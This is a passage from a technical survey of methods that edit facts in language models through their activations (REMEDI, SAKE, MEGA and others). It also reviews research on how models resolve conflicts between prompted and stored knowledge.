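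- **o**′, the final-layer vector that the model produces for Cat Stevens.
- The row for "guitar" in the matrix that converts final vectors into word scores.

The oracle sets an upper limit because the edit is meant to approximate **s**′ without copying it. The other two vectors test a less interesting possible explanation of success, that the edit just writes the word "guitar" at Davis's position and later attention copies it to the end of the sentence. If so, inserting the object's own vector should work about as well.

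For the plotted relations, the edit's success rate rose and fell across layers with the oracle's and differed from that of the two object vectors. This is good evidence that the edit changes Davis's vector the way a different subject would, at least as far as the instrument can measure.

The comparison has no prompting baseline, which would measure how often GPT-J answers "guitar" when the prompt says "Miles Davis plays the guitar". The omission makes sense in a paper about how the model computes its answers, but it leaves open whether the edit works better than stating the fact in the prompt.

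The test also doesn't measure what else changes. The oracle passes it by replacing everything about Miles Davis with everything about Cat Stevens, including his birthplace. A low-rank edit should change less, since it uses only the directions that matter most for the relation, but the success rate can't confirm this. In one published example, the edit changed the past tense of "close" from "closed" to "walked", which counts as a success even though nobody would want to teach a model this.

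### Linear relational concepts

An edit at a single layer does not remove information that attention has already copied to other tokens. If the experimenter changes "Davis" after layer 9, the tokens "plays" and "the" have already attended to the original "Davis" in earlier layers, and they carry what they copied into the rest of the run. The later the edit, the more old information has been copied. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues call this leakage. They found that edits began to fail at layers where the map still predicted the model's answers well. The oracle began to fail at similar layers, which suggests that the failures come from changing one vector at one layer rather than from the map.

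Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, avoid leakage by editing the subject's last token at every layer. They build one vector, which they call a linear relational concept, for each pair of relation and object, such as "plays the instrument: guitar". Building each vector takes three steps.

First, they compute a relation map much as before, from 20 examples with a variety of objects. They leave out β and every example the model answers wrongly. They also take the object's vector from a layer before the final one (layer 21 in Llama-2-7B) and average it over all the object's tokens. The original map uses only the first token, so it can't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton".

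Second, they run the map backwards for each training example with the object in question, using a pseudoinverse of rank 192, and average the results:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_o = \mathrm{mean}\left[W^\dagger(\mathbf{o} - b)\right]$$

Third, they scale the average to length 1, which gives the concept vector **v**ₒ. To see which instrument the model associates with a musician, they take the dot product of the musician's vector with each instrument's concept vector and pick the instrument with the highest score.

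To change trumpet to guitar, they subtract the trumpet vector and add the guitar vector. At layer l the edit is

$$\Delta\mathbf{s}^{(l)} = \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}^{(l)}\rVert\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{guitar}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{trumpet}})$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{h}^{(l)}\rVert$ is the length of the hidden vector at that layer and α is 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama-2-7B. If the two concept vectors are at right angles, each edit is about 7% as long as GPT-J's hidden vector. These small changes add up, because each layer adds to the same running sum.

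Apart from its length, this edit is the same for every trumpeter. The relation map's edit differs between people because it starts from the model's output for each person, such as Miles Davis. Editing all layers solves the leakage problem, but a successful edit then no longer shows which layer's vector the model used.

The best rank was about 200 of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, close to the rank that worked for the original maps. When Chanin and colleagues built a concept from a single training fact, edits succeeded 70% of the time when that fact had a different object from the concept, and 31% when the objects were the same. They suspect that variety among the objects has a regularizing effect, but they don't know why the difference is so large.

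The method needs at least one training example for each object, and testing it requires a second subject with the same object. Chanin and colleagues therefore had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capital cities.

### REMEDI

Neither of these methods can add a fact for which the model has no example. REMEDI starts from a sentence instead, so in principle it can handle anything a sentence can express. Hernandez, Li and Andreas calculate the new subject representation as

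$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{entity}} + W\mathbf{h}_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here **h**_entity is the ordinary vector at the last token of the subject's name. To get **h**_attr, REMEDI runs the model on a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the guitar" and averages the vectors of the words after the name. W and b then convert this average into a change to the subject's vector. REMEDI uses the same W and b for all the relations in its training data. A relation map also has a W and b, but they convert subjects into objects and cover only one relation.

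Training adjusts W and b while the language model stays fixed. Each training example has an unfinished sentence, the new attribute, and a word that should follow once the attribute is in place. The loss has three terms. The first is low when the new answer, $t_{\text{tgt}}$, is probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} = -\log p(t_{\text{tgt}} \mid x, \mathbf{h}_{\text{entity}} = \mathbf{z})$$

For Miles Davis, $x$ is "Miles Davis plays the" and $t_{\text{tgt}}$ is "guitar". The second term is low when the old answer, "trumpet", is improbable:

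$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \log p(t_{\text{prior}} \mid x, \mathbf{h}_{\text{entity}} = \mathbf{z})$$

With these two terms alone, training could find an edit that makes the model predict "guitar" at every position, even straight after the name. The third term prevents this by penalizing changes to the predictions at the tokens in between:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot \mid x_{<i}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{entity}} = \mathbf{z}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

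The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

For CounterFact, Hernandez, Li and Andreas set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10. They set λ₁ to 0 in the experiment on occupations, because GPT-J did not strongly associate a name like Anita with any particular occupation.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas trained REMEDI on 5,000 examples from each dataset. After that, a new edit requires running the model on the new sentence, but no further training. On CounterFact, REMEDI made the new object more probable than the old one in over 95% of cases where the attribute had not appeared in training. They name the need to collect training examples as the method's main limitation.

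To choose a layer, they trained a separate editor for every layer of GPT-J and compared the results. They chose layer 1 for CounterFact, where early layers worked best, and layer 12 for occupations, where early and middle layers did about equally well. They suggest that an edit has to come early to override something the model learned in training. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the early MLPs add most of the information about the subject. An edit at layer 1 comes before most of that process, so the later layers can build on the new fact.

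On CounterFact, REMEDI added a vector several times as long as the subject representation, and the edited vector was sometimes more than twice as long as the original. For the unfamiliar first names in the occupation experiment, the added vector was much shorter than the original. The difference may arise because a famous subject needs a stronger signal to attract later attention heads. Edits as large as those on CounterFact can overwrite more than the intended fact. After an edit that associated Wiener schnitzel with Japan, GPT-J described it as a Japanese anime series.

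### SAKE

In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) argue that most editing methods fit one prompt too closely, so the edit fails when someone asks the question differently. SAKE instead treats a fact as a set of sentences. Unlike the methods above, it acts on the last token of the prompt (in our example, "the") at the last layer, where the model has almost finished working out its answer.

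For each edit, a language model such as GPT-4 first writes about 100 rewordings of the unfinished sentence, all of which should end with the new object. One might be "The instrument that Miles Davis plays is the". Scialanga and colleagues then collect two sets of final-layer vectors. The source set represents the old fact and comes from running the rewordings as they are, and again after an instruction to repeat the sentence with "trumpet" at the end. The target set represents the new fact. For the running example, one of its prompts would be:

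> Do not mention 'trumpet'. Repeat this sentence: 'Miles Davis plays the guitar'. Miles Davis plays the

The next step is to find a function that moves the source set onto the target set. Scialanga and colleagues use an affine map from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If μₛ and μₜ are the means of the two sets and Σₛ and Σₜ their covariance matrices, which describe how the vectors spread around each mean, the map is

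$$m(\mathbf{h}) = A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

where A is the symmetric positive-definite matrix (one that stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions without flipping any of them) for which

$$A\,\Sigma_s\,A = \Sigma_t$$

This condition gives the moved vectors the same spread as the target set, and **b** gives them the same mean.

In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose the source values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Then A = 3 and b = 4. The full map sends a source value of 3, which is one standard deviation above the source mean, to 13, which is one standard deviation above the target mean. Many steering methods only add the difference between the means, which would send it to 11. On reworded CounterFact questions,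 GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 35% of the time with this shift and 85% with the full map.

A few hundred sentences are too few to estimate how the source vectors vary across all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL or all 4,096 of Llama-2-7B. Calculating A requires inverting Σₛ, which is impossible if there are directions in which the source vectors do not vary. Scialanga and colleagues therefore add a regularization term, which is larger for Llama-2-7B than for GPT-2 XL.

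The map would also change the model's answer about Louis Armstrong if SAKE applied it to every prompt, so SAKE uses a scope detector to decide when to apply it. The detector converts each prompt into a vector and measures its distance to the centre of the source set. If the distance is below a threshold ε, SAKE replaces the final vector **h** with m(**h**). Otherwise the model answers as usual. A larger ε includes more rewordings but also more unrelated questions. The detector therefore largely determines SAKE's specificity, just as LightEdit's selector does when the facts are in text. Each edit has its own map, so it is easy to add or remove one without affecting the others.

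Because SAKE changes the vector at the last layer, the model has no layers left in which to work out what follows from the new fact before it chooses the next word. For example, if the new fact is that Miles Davis plays the guitar, his instrument belongs to the strings and not the brass, but a map fitted to "trumpet" and "guitar" was not fitted to produce that answer. To cover such cases, Scialanga and colleagues also had the language model write prompts about the fact's consequences and included them in the source and target sets. They used 10 such prompts per edit for GPT-2 XL and about 50 for Llama-2-7B.

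For the same reason, a successful SAKE edit reveals little about how the model represents Miles Davis. The edit changes what the model is about to output about him but leaves his vector at "Davis" unchanged.

### MEGA

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, keep most of SAKE but move the edit to earlier layers. To decide where it should go, they looked at what changes inside a model when other editing methods succeed. They examined GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B after edits with fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and IKE, and scored the contribution of each layer's attention and MLP to a possible answer y:

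$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c}) - \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h})$$

Here **h** is the running sum at the last token before the component acts, and **c** is what the component adds. The probabilities come from decoding each vector as if it were the model's final one. Cao and colleagues then subtracted the score before the edit from the score after it.

The pattern was similar for all four methods, even IKE, which changes no weights. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new object, and attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. The score captures only a component's direct effect on the answer, so it misses any effect the component has by changing the input to later layers.

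MEGA therefore applies a SAKE-style map at every layer in a chosen window, such as layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL (which has 48 layers, numbered from 0). Each map acts on the running sum after attention has added its output and before the MLP adds its own. The source and target vectors again come from reworded prompts, and SAKE's scope detector determines when to apply the maps. Before fitting the maps, Cao and colleagues reduce the vectors to 512 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. They found this more stable than using the full vectors.

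They also varied where the edit acts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 120 CounterFact edits:

| Layers edited | Attention output only | Running sum after attention | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 18% | 22% | 1% |
| 15–40 | 98% | 99% | 3% |
| 31–47 | 23% | 100% | 2% |

Edits to the MLP output alone hardly ever work, and edits to attention alone work only in the middle window. Both results support the attribution analysis. But MEGA's standard version (third column) does just as well in the late window as in the middle one, with the same advantage over SAKE on reworded questions (93% compared with 85%). SAKE succeeded in 99% of these edits by changing only the last layer. So the choice of the middle window doesn't explain MEGA's good results on CounterFact.

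The failure in the early layers is easier to understand. MEGA edits the end of the prompt but not the name "Davis", so if the edit stops at layer 25, attention in later layers can still bring "trumpet" over from the name. This is the same kind of problem as leakage, except that the old information arrives after the edit.

### How much the edits depend on prompts

All of these methods need text at some stage to find out what the new object looks like in the model's own vectors. They differ in what that text contains:

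| Method | Where the edit acts | Source of the new object | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation map | Last token of the name, one layer | The model's output for another subject | 8 facts per relation |
| Linear relational concept | Last token of the name, every layer | Training subjects with the same object | 20 facts per relation |
| REMEDI | Last token of the name, one layer | A sentence that states the new fact | 5,000 training examples |
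| SAKE | Last token of the prompt, last layer | Prompts that tell the model to give the new answer | About 100 rewordings per edit |
| MEGA | Last token of the prompt, a window of layers | Reworded prompts, as in SAKE | About 100 rewordings per edit |

To edit a model's representation of Miles Davis with a relation map, the experimenter has to prompt the model about the guitarist Cat Stevens, but never states in a prompt that Davis plays the guitar. The edit combines information already stored in the model about the two musicians. Linear relational concepts work the same way, but use an average over several guitarists instead of one.

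REMEDI needs a sentence that states the new fact. The model encodes that sentence in a separate run, and W transfers the encoding to the run that answers the question. If the encoding is poor, the edit will be poor. REMEDI can still do better than putting the sentence in the prompt, because its training directly rewards the right answer and prompting involves no such training.

SAKE depends on prompting even more. Its target vectors come from a model that has just been given the new fact as an instruction, which is an in-context edit. If the model didn't follow the instruction for some of the rewordings and was still about to output "trumpet", the target set would contain vectors for the wrong answer. SAKE then fits a function that reproduces the instruction's effect without the instruction. The persuasion tokens of Youssef and colleagues are similar in that training adjusts them until a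 short prompt has the effect of a long one.

SAKE and prompting both start from the model's response to a statement of the new fact. SAKE adds about 100 rewordings, a fitted map and a detector that determines when to apply the map, while the prompting baseline in the same paper is a single "Imagine that" sentence. If SAKE does better, the extra preparation may be the reason. A fairer comparison would use a prompting method with a similar amount of preparation, such as IKE with a retrieval step.

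*TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) stores each fact as a text note and adds one of two activation vectors, neither of which contains the fact, as the model answers. One vector pushes the model to use the note when the question is about that fact, and the other pushes it to keep its own answer when the question is about something else. Without the note, a model with these vectors gives the new answer to 1.7% of CounterFact questions, the same as an unmodified model. This is weak evidence about whether vectors can hold facts, because Zhao and Wu did not design theirs to do so. They also cite a direct test by Jumle, in which models made clean use of a fact at most 15% of the time when a steering vector alone carried it, and 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. SAKE scores much higher, but its scores don't necessarily contradict Jumle's result, because SAKE fits a whole matrix for each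 fact and applies it just before the model answers.

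## What happens when the prompt contradicts what the model has stored?

Recent models almost always repeat a false answer that a single sentence in the prompt gives them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

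In some of these cases the model had little stored knowledge to override. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude answered 52%. But knowing the answer made little difference. In a variant that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it accepted the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong.

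### Why early studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and their models still gave the stored answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and their models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata, who cites both figures, argues that the passages explain the difference. Changing only the name in a passage about Paris leaves the rest of the text describing Paris, and the model can detect that mismatch, which a passage written from scratch doesn't have.

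Jeripity Venkata didn't test this explanation, but Fouilhé and colleagues provide some direct evidence for it. They replaced a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. Reliance on the prompt rose in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Coherent support may work partly by making the prompt longer. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B, one of a family of openly released research models, followed the prompt 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other families, the same filler often lowered the rate, by up to 39 points in Ministral-3 models. Coherent support makes models follow the prompt more often in every family, but in Pythia its effect is hard to separate from the effect of adding text.

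The number of passages in the prompt also affects how often a model gives its memorized answer. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models read 50 to 100 passages and gave a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time.

### How well the model knows the fact

Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three groups by how many Wikipedia page views their subjects receive. With a lone false sentence, fame made little difference except in Llama 4 Maverick. It mattered much more once the model had committed itself. In this version the model first answered the question, and its answer stayed in the conversation. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in percent:

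| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

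A reminder such as "You said X" within a single message had much less effect on GPT-5.5 than the two-turn conversation did. The model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time with the reminder and 84.0% of the time in the two-turn conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the two-turn version told the model that the new source disagreed, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

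News events allow a cleaner test of stored knowledge, because a model can't have memorized an event that happened after its training data ended. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models questions about news events and gave them passages that supported a planted false answer. GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer in 42.7% of cases for events before its training cutoff and 92.0% for later ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. Lai and Huang instructed the models to give the answer they believed correct if the passage contradicted their knowledge, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 resisted much more often than GPT-5.5 did in the PopQA test.

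A subject's popularity only roughly predicts how firmly a model holds a fact about it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of 31 cases, but the effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly. Augenstein reports that facts that change often are harder to override than facts that never change, and that how often a fact changes predicts resistance better than popularity does. But in Jeripity Venkata's data, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry had no predictive value after accounting for page views. The two findings may be compatible, because people can edit a film's entry often even though its director never changes.

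How often a model keeps its stored answer can also depend on the relation being changed. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept both text and images, only on facts each model had already stored. Ministral-3-8B kept its stored answer 89% of the time when the prompt named a building in text and gave a false country for it, but never when the prompt gave a false birth year for a celebrity. Gemma-3-12B kept its stored answer in only 2% of the building cases and 3% of the birth-year cases. A prompting baseline measured on one relation can therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same model.

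*That's Deprecated!* found a similar contrast in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The models mostly gave their stored answers when asked about capital cities but followed the prompt when asked about Olympic medallists, who are less widely known.

### Plausible claims and repeated ones

Models are much worse at ignoring a false claim when it is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established each model's own answer to a question by asking it in several ways, then wrote passages that contradicted that answer. For example, they asked what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model answered that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact had made them, a plausible contradiction was that the gravity of Mars had caused them, and an implausible one was that they came from a dance party.

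Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The drop for plausible contradictions favours prompting on CounterFact, where the new object is generally the same kind of thing as the one it replaces, such as another city or another language.

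The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, didn't work perfectly either. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its stored knowledge. Stored knowledge can thus interfere even when the model is instructed to ignore it.

Sun and colleagues took passages that contradicted what the models had stored, added an explanation of the contradiction to some, and repeated others until they reached the same length. Repetition helped at least as much as explanation on questions about the passage, and it interfered less when the models were supposed to use their own knowledge. In most of the remaining errors, the models gave whichever answer appeared more often in the text.

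The same conflict can distort an edit's score when a model does the grading. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference answer, and it sometimes marked a matching answer wrong because the content was false. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between the human graders. A model that grades fact edits could similarly reject the edited answer "guitar" because it has stored the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet.

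### Wording and instructions

How a prompt expresses a false fact can affect how persuasive it is. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each and compared the responses of 16 models. For each statement, they asked two questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is, and counted a model as persuaded only if it answered yes to the first and no to the second. They excluded facts that the model didn't already know.

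Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), suppositions, appeals to authority, formal language and the tone people use with children persuaded models more than average. Reports of someone's belief, hedged claims, rhetorical questions and counterfactual conditionals persuaded them less. The weaker effect of counterfactual conditionals is partly correct behavior, because "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital. The "Imagine that" prefix from Cohen and colleagues is a supposition, one of the more effective types.

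The form of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false statement but reworded the question, for instance from "What is the capital of Poland?" to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, this kind of rewording changed how often the model gave its stored answer by up to 95 percentage points.

An explicit instruction about which source to use has a similarly large effect on the most recent models. Jeripity Venkata showed five models the same 100 false sentences with two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five gave its answer 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

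Some instructions favour one source without appearing to. Lai and Huang asked models to check whether a passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted planted answers about events before the cutoff 74.8% of the time, up from 42.7%, and o4-mini did so 87.0% of the time, up from 33.9%. The prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

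To separate the two parts of the instruction, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 questions about later events, this prompt raised o4-mini's adoption from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% for the prompt that included the check. The check had a larger effect in Llama 4 Maverick, where adoption rose from 90.7% to 96.7% without it but fell to 79.2% with it. The prompts also differed in other wording, so these comparisons only approximate the effect of each part. When a prompt gave priority to the model's own knowledge instead, the models recovered at least 82.5% of the correct answers they had lost under the checking prompt.

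A fair prompting baseline for an activation edit should include an instruction to use the new fact. If the prompt only states the fact, the model may answer from what it has stored instead, so a failure doesn't show that the model is unable to use the statement.

Smaller open models differ in how readily they make that choice. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all their models and relations. Du and colleagues found the same trend in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, but not in Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues also found no consistent effect from training a model to follow instructions, which lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3. Size can't be the deciding factor in general, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are probably much larger than any of these models, yet they accept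 a lone false sentence almost every time.

Most of these experiments use artificial conflicts. Augenstein reports that such tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read, and that conflicts are rare in text retrieved from real sources.

### Heads that copy and heads that oppose copying

To find out which parts of a model settle the conflict, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts of this form:

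> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact that each stated a false fact. In 96% of cases, the model ranked the object stated in the prompt (e.g. Google) above the true one (e.g. Apple). They describe this as a competition between two mechanisms, one that copies an object from the prompt and one that recalls a fact from the weights.

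They measured each head's part in the competition by converting its output at the last token into scores for words, as if it were the model's final vector. If $o^*$ is the object stated in the prompt and $o$ the stored one, the head's contribution is

$$\Delta = \text{score}(o^*) - \text{score}(o)$$

A positive Δ favours Google and a negative one favours Apple. Attention contributed more than the MLPs, and nearly all the competition took place after the fifth layer. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the stated object. Head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10) opposed it, and together they accounted for about 70% of the network's negative contributions.

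The opposing heads, like the copying heads, attend mainly to the word "Google" in the first sentence. Copying heads raise the score of "Google", while opposing heads lower it. The opposing heads don't get "Apple" from the name "iPhone"; the score of "Apple" comes mostly from other parts of the model. The model predicts "Apple" if that score is higher than the score of "Google" after these changes.

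Ortu and colleagues tested the two heads by switching them off, and the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. They also made the heads stronger by multiplying a single attention weight in each:

$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha A_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the last token of the prompt, $j$ is the position of "Google" and α is 5. The heads then subtracted much more from the score of "Google", and the share of factual answers rose to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

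### Do the opposing heads recall facts?

Ortu and colleagues present the stronger attention as a boost to factual recall, but a head that lowers the score of whatever the prompt has just stated would produce the same result without any access to the facts. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations by putting the true object in the first sentence, so that the prompt stated, for example, that Apple developed the iPhone. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening their attention should not reduce accuracy on these prompts. However, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% with α at 5 and below 70% with α at 10. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

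This is strong evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, and it agrees with McDougall and colleagues' earlier finding that L10H7 suppresses copying on many kinds of text. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 up to tenfold, the model mostly went on copying the false object as before, although a large α could in principle damage the model whichever head it was applied to.

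Many of the factual answers may also be copied, but from a different part of the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the right answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does when the question is who made it. With α at 10, GPT-2 gave the factual answer in 71% of these cases. When the name didn't contain the answer, it gave the factual answer in only 23% of cases, and neither the true object nor the false one in 45%. Once "Google" is suppressed, GPT-2's next candidate is often not the stored fact. On prompts where the name contained no hint, Pythia-6.9B did somewhat better, with factual answers rising from about 30% to 40%.

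Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly, but GPT-2 small's top answer was right for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After removing the rest and adding suitable prompts from the Pythia set, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main result. Strengthening the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

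They increased the share of factual answers even more, without touching the heads, by replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). GPT-2 then gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time. Much of the original 96% must therefore come from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. The bare prefix "Miles Davis plays the guitar. Miles Davis plays the" has the same repetition, which probably explains some of its near-perfect efficacy on CounterFact. Repetition can't be the only cause, though, since the prefix still worked in most cases when Zheng and colleagues reworded the question.

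The two-head account doesn't fit the newer Llama 3.1 8B well. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head in that model that strongly favoured copying, but none that opposed copying as strongly. Switching off the copying head or strengthening the two main opposing heads had little effect, and factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Copying and recall may depend on more heads in this model, or converting a head's output directly into word scores may fail to identify the important ones.

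### Context heads and memory heads can switch roles

Other researchers divide attention heads into context heads, which bring in information from the prompt, and memory heads, which bring in stored information. Paraselli and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues (2024), who found both kinds and could shift a model's preference between the two sources by removing some of the heads. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Li and colleagues also found that the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

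Subject matter can also reverse a head's role. Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B that favours the prompt when the answer is a location and the stored fact when it is a language. Its contribution averages close to zero over the whole dataset, so a search for important heads would miss it. "Context head" is therefore best read as describing what a head does on a particular set of prompts.

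The MLPs at the tokens of the subject's name are also involved, along with the attention heads at the end of the sentence. When Paraselli and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the false statement, models gave their stored answers more often, mainly because the MLPs there resumed their usual recall.

### Changing the source or changing the fact

An intervention on these heads changes which source the model uses, but it doesn't supply a new fact. If the prompt states that Miles Davis plays the guitar, suppressing copying may bring back "trumpet". Strengthening copying may make "guitar" more likely, but only because the word is already in the prompt. An activation edit of the kind Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues made to Davis's vector is meant to change the fact itself. The difference shows up when the experimenter varies the prompt. If each intervention worked perfectly,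 the model would answer as follows:

| Intervention | Prompt states that Davis plays the guitar | Prompt states that Davis plays the violin | Prompt states nothing about his instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen copying | guitar | violin | trumpet |
| Suppress copying | trumpet | trumpet | trumpet |
| Edit Davis's vector to "guitar" | guitar | guitar or violin, depending on which source wins | guitar |

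The last column is the most useful test because only the edit to Davis's vector produces "guitar" there. The vectors in TASK Memory fail this test because they are designed only to control whether the model uses a stored note.

*That's Deprecated!* also uses activation vectors to push Llama 3 models towards either the prompt or their stored knowledge, both in factual questions and in programming tasks where the prompt declares a function obsolete. The vectors raised the success rate by at most 12.6% over a random baseline, and the results depended on the model's size, the task and the direction of the push.

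A model's activations contain information about whether it is using the prompt or what it has stored. A simple classifier trained on the factual questions could tell from the 8-billion-weight model's activations which source the code it wrote relied on, with 80.65% accuracy in the best layer. In most layers, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Augenstein describes a broader comparison of ways to control a model's use of context, from simple prompts to changes in its internals, in which no method was clearly best.

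## Which method changes the answer more reliably?

The papers that introduced REMEDI, SAKE and MEGA all compare an activation edit with a prompt that states the same fact. In most of their tests, the edit produced the new answer more often. But the edits had training examples, rewordings or a scope detector that the prompts lacked, and the old models tested often failed to use the information in their prompts. The edits' advantage shrinks, and in one test reverses, when the prompt gets similar help or the model uses the prompt better.

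### REMEDI and the same sentence in the prompt

The occupation test gave both methods the same information. Hernandez, Li and Andreas took the second sentence of each person's biography, because the first often names the occupation, and either put it in the prompt or turned it into an edit to the activations. For Anita, that sentence was about the area served by her legal office. With the sentence in the prompt, GPT-J wrote that she was a licensed practical nurse who had been practising law for over 30 years. The legal theme appeared in the output but didn't determine her occupation. When the edit was used instead, GPT-J called her an attorney.

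The results for GPT-J favour the edit, but those for a larger model don't. The table shows how often each model ranked the right occupation first among the 28 candidates, in percent:

| Model | Name only | Sentence in the prompt | Edit only | Sentence and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 8 | 27 | 8 |
| GPT-J | 5 | 55 | 66 | 71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 71 | 64 | 72 |

GPT-2 XL made almost no use of the sentence in the prompt, so the edit helped a lot. Llama-2-13B used the sentence well and scored 7 points higher with it than with the edit. Adding the edit to the sentence raised the score by 16 points in GPT-J but only 1 in Llama-2-13B. REMEDI therefore seems to help mainly when a model makes poor use of its prompt, although three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

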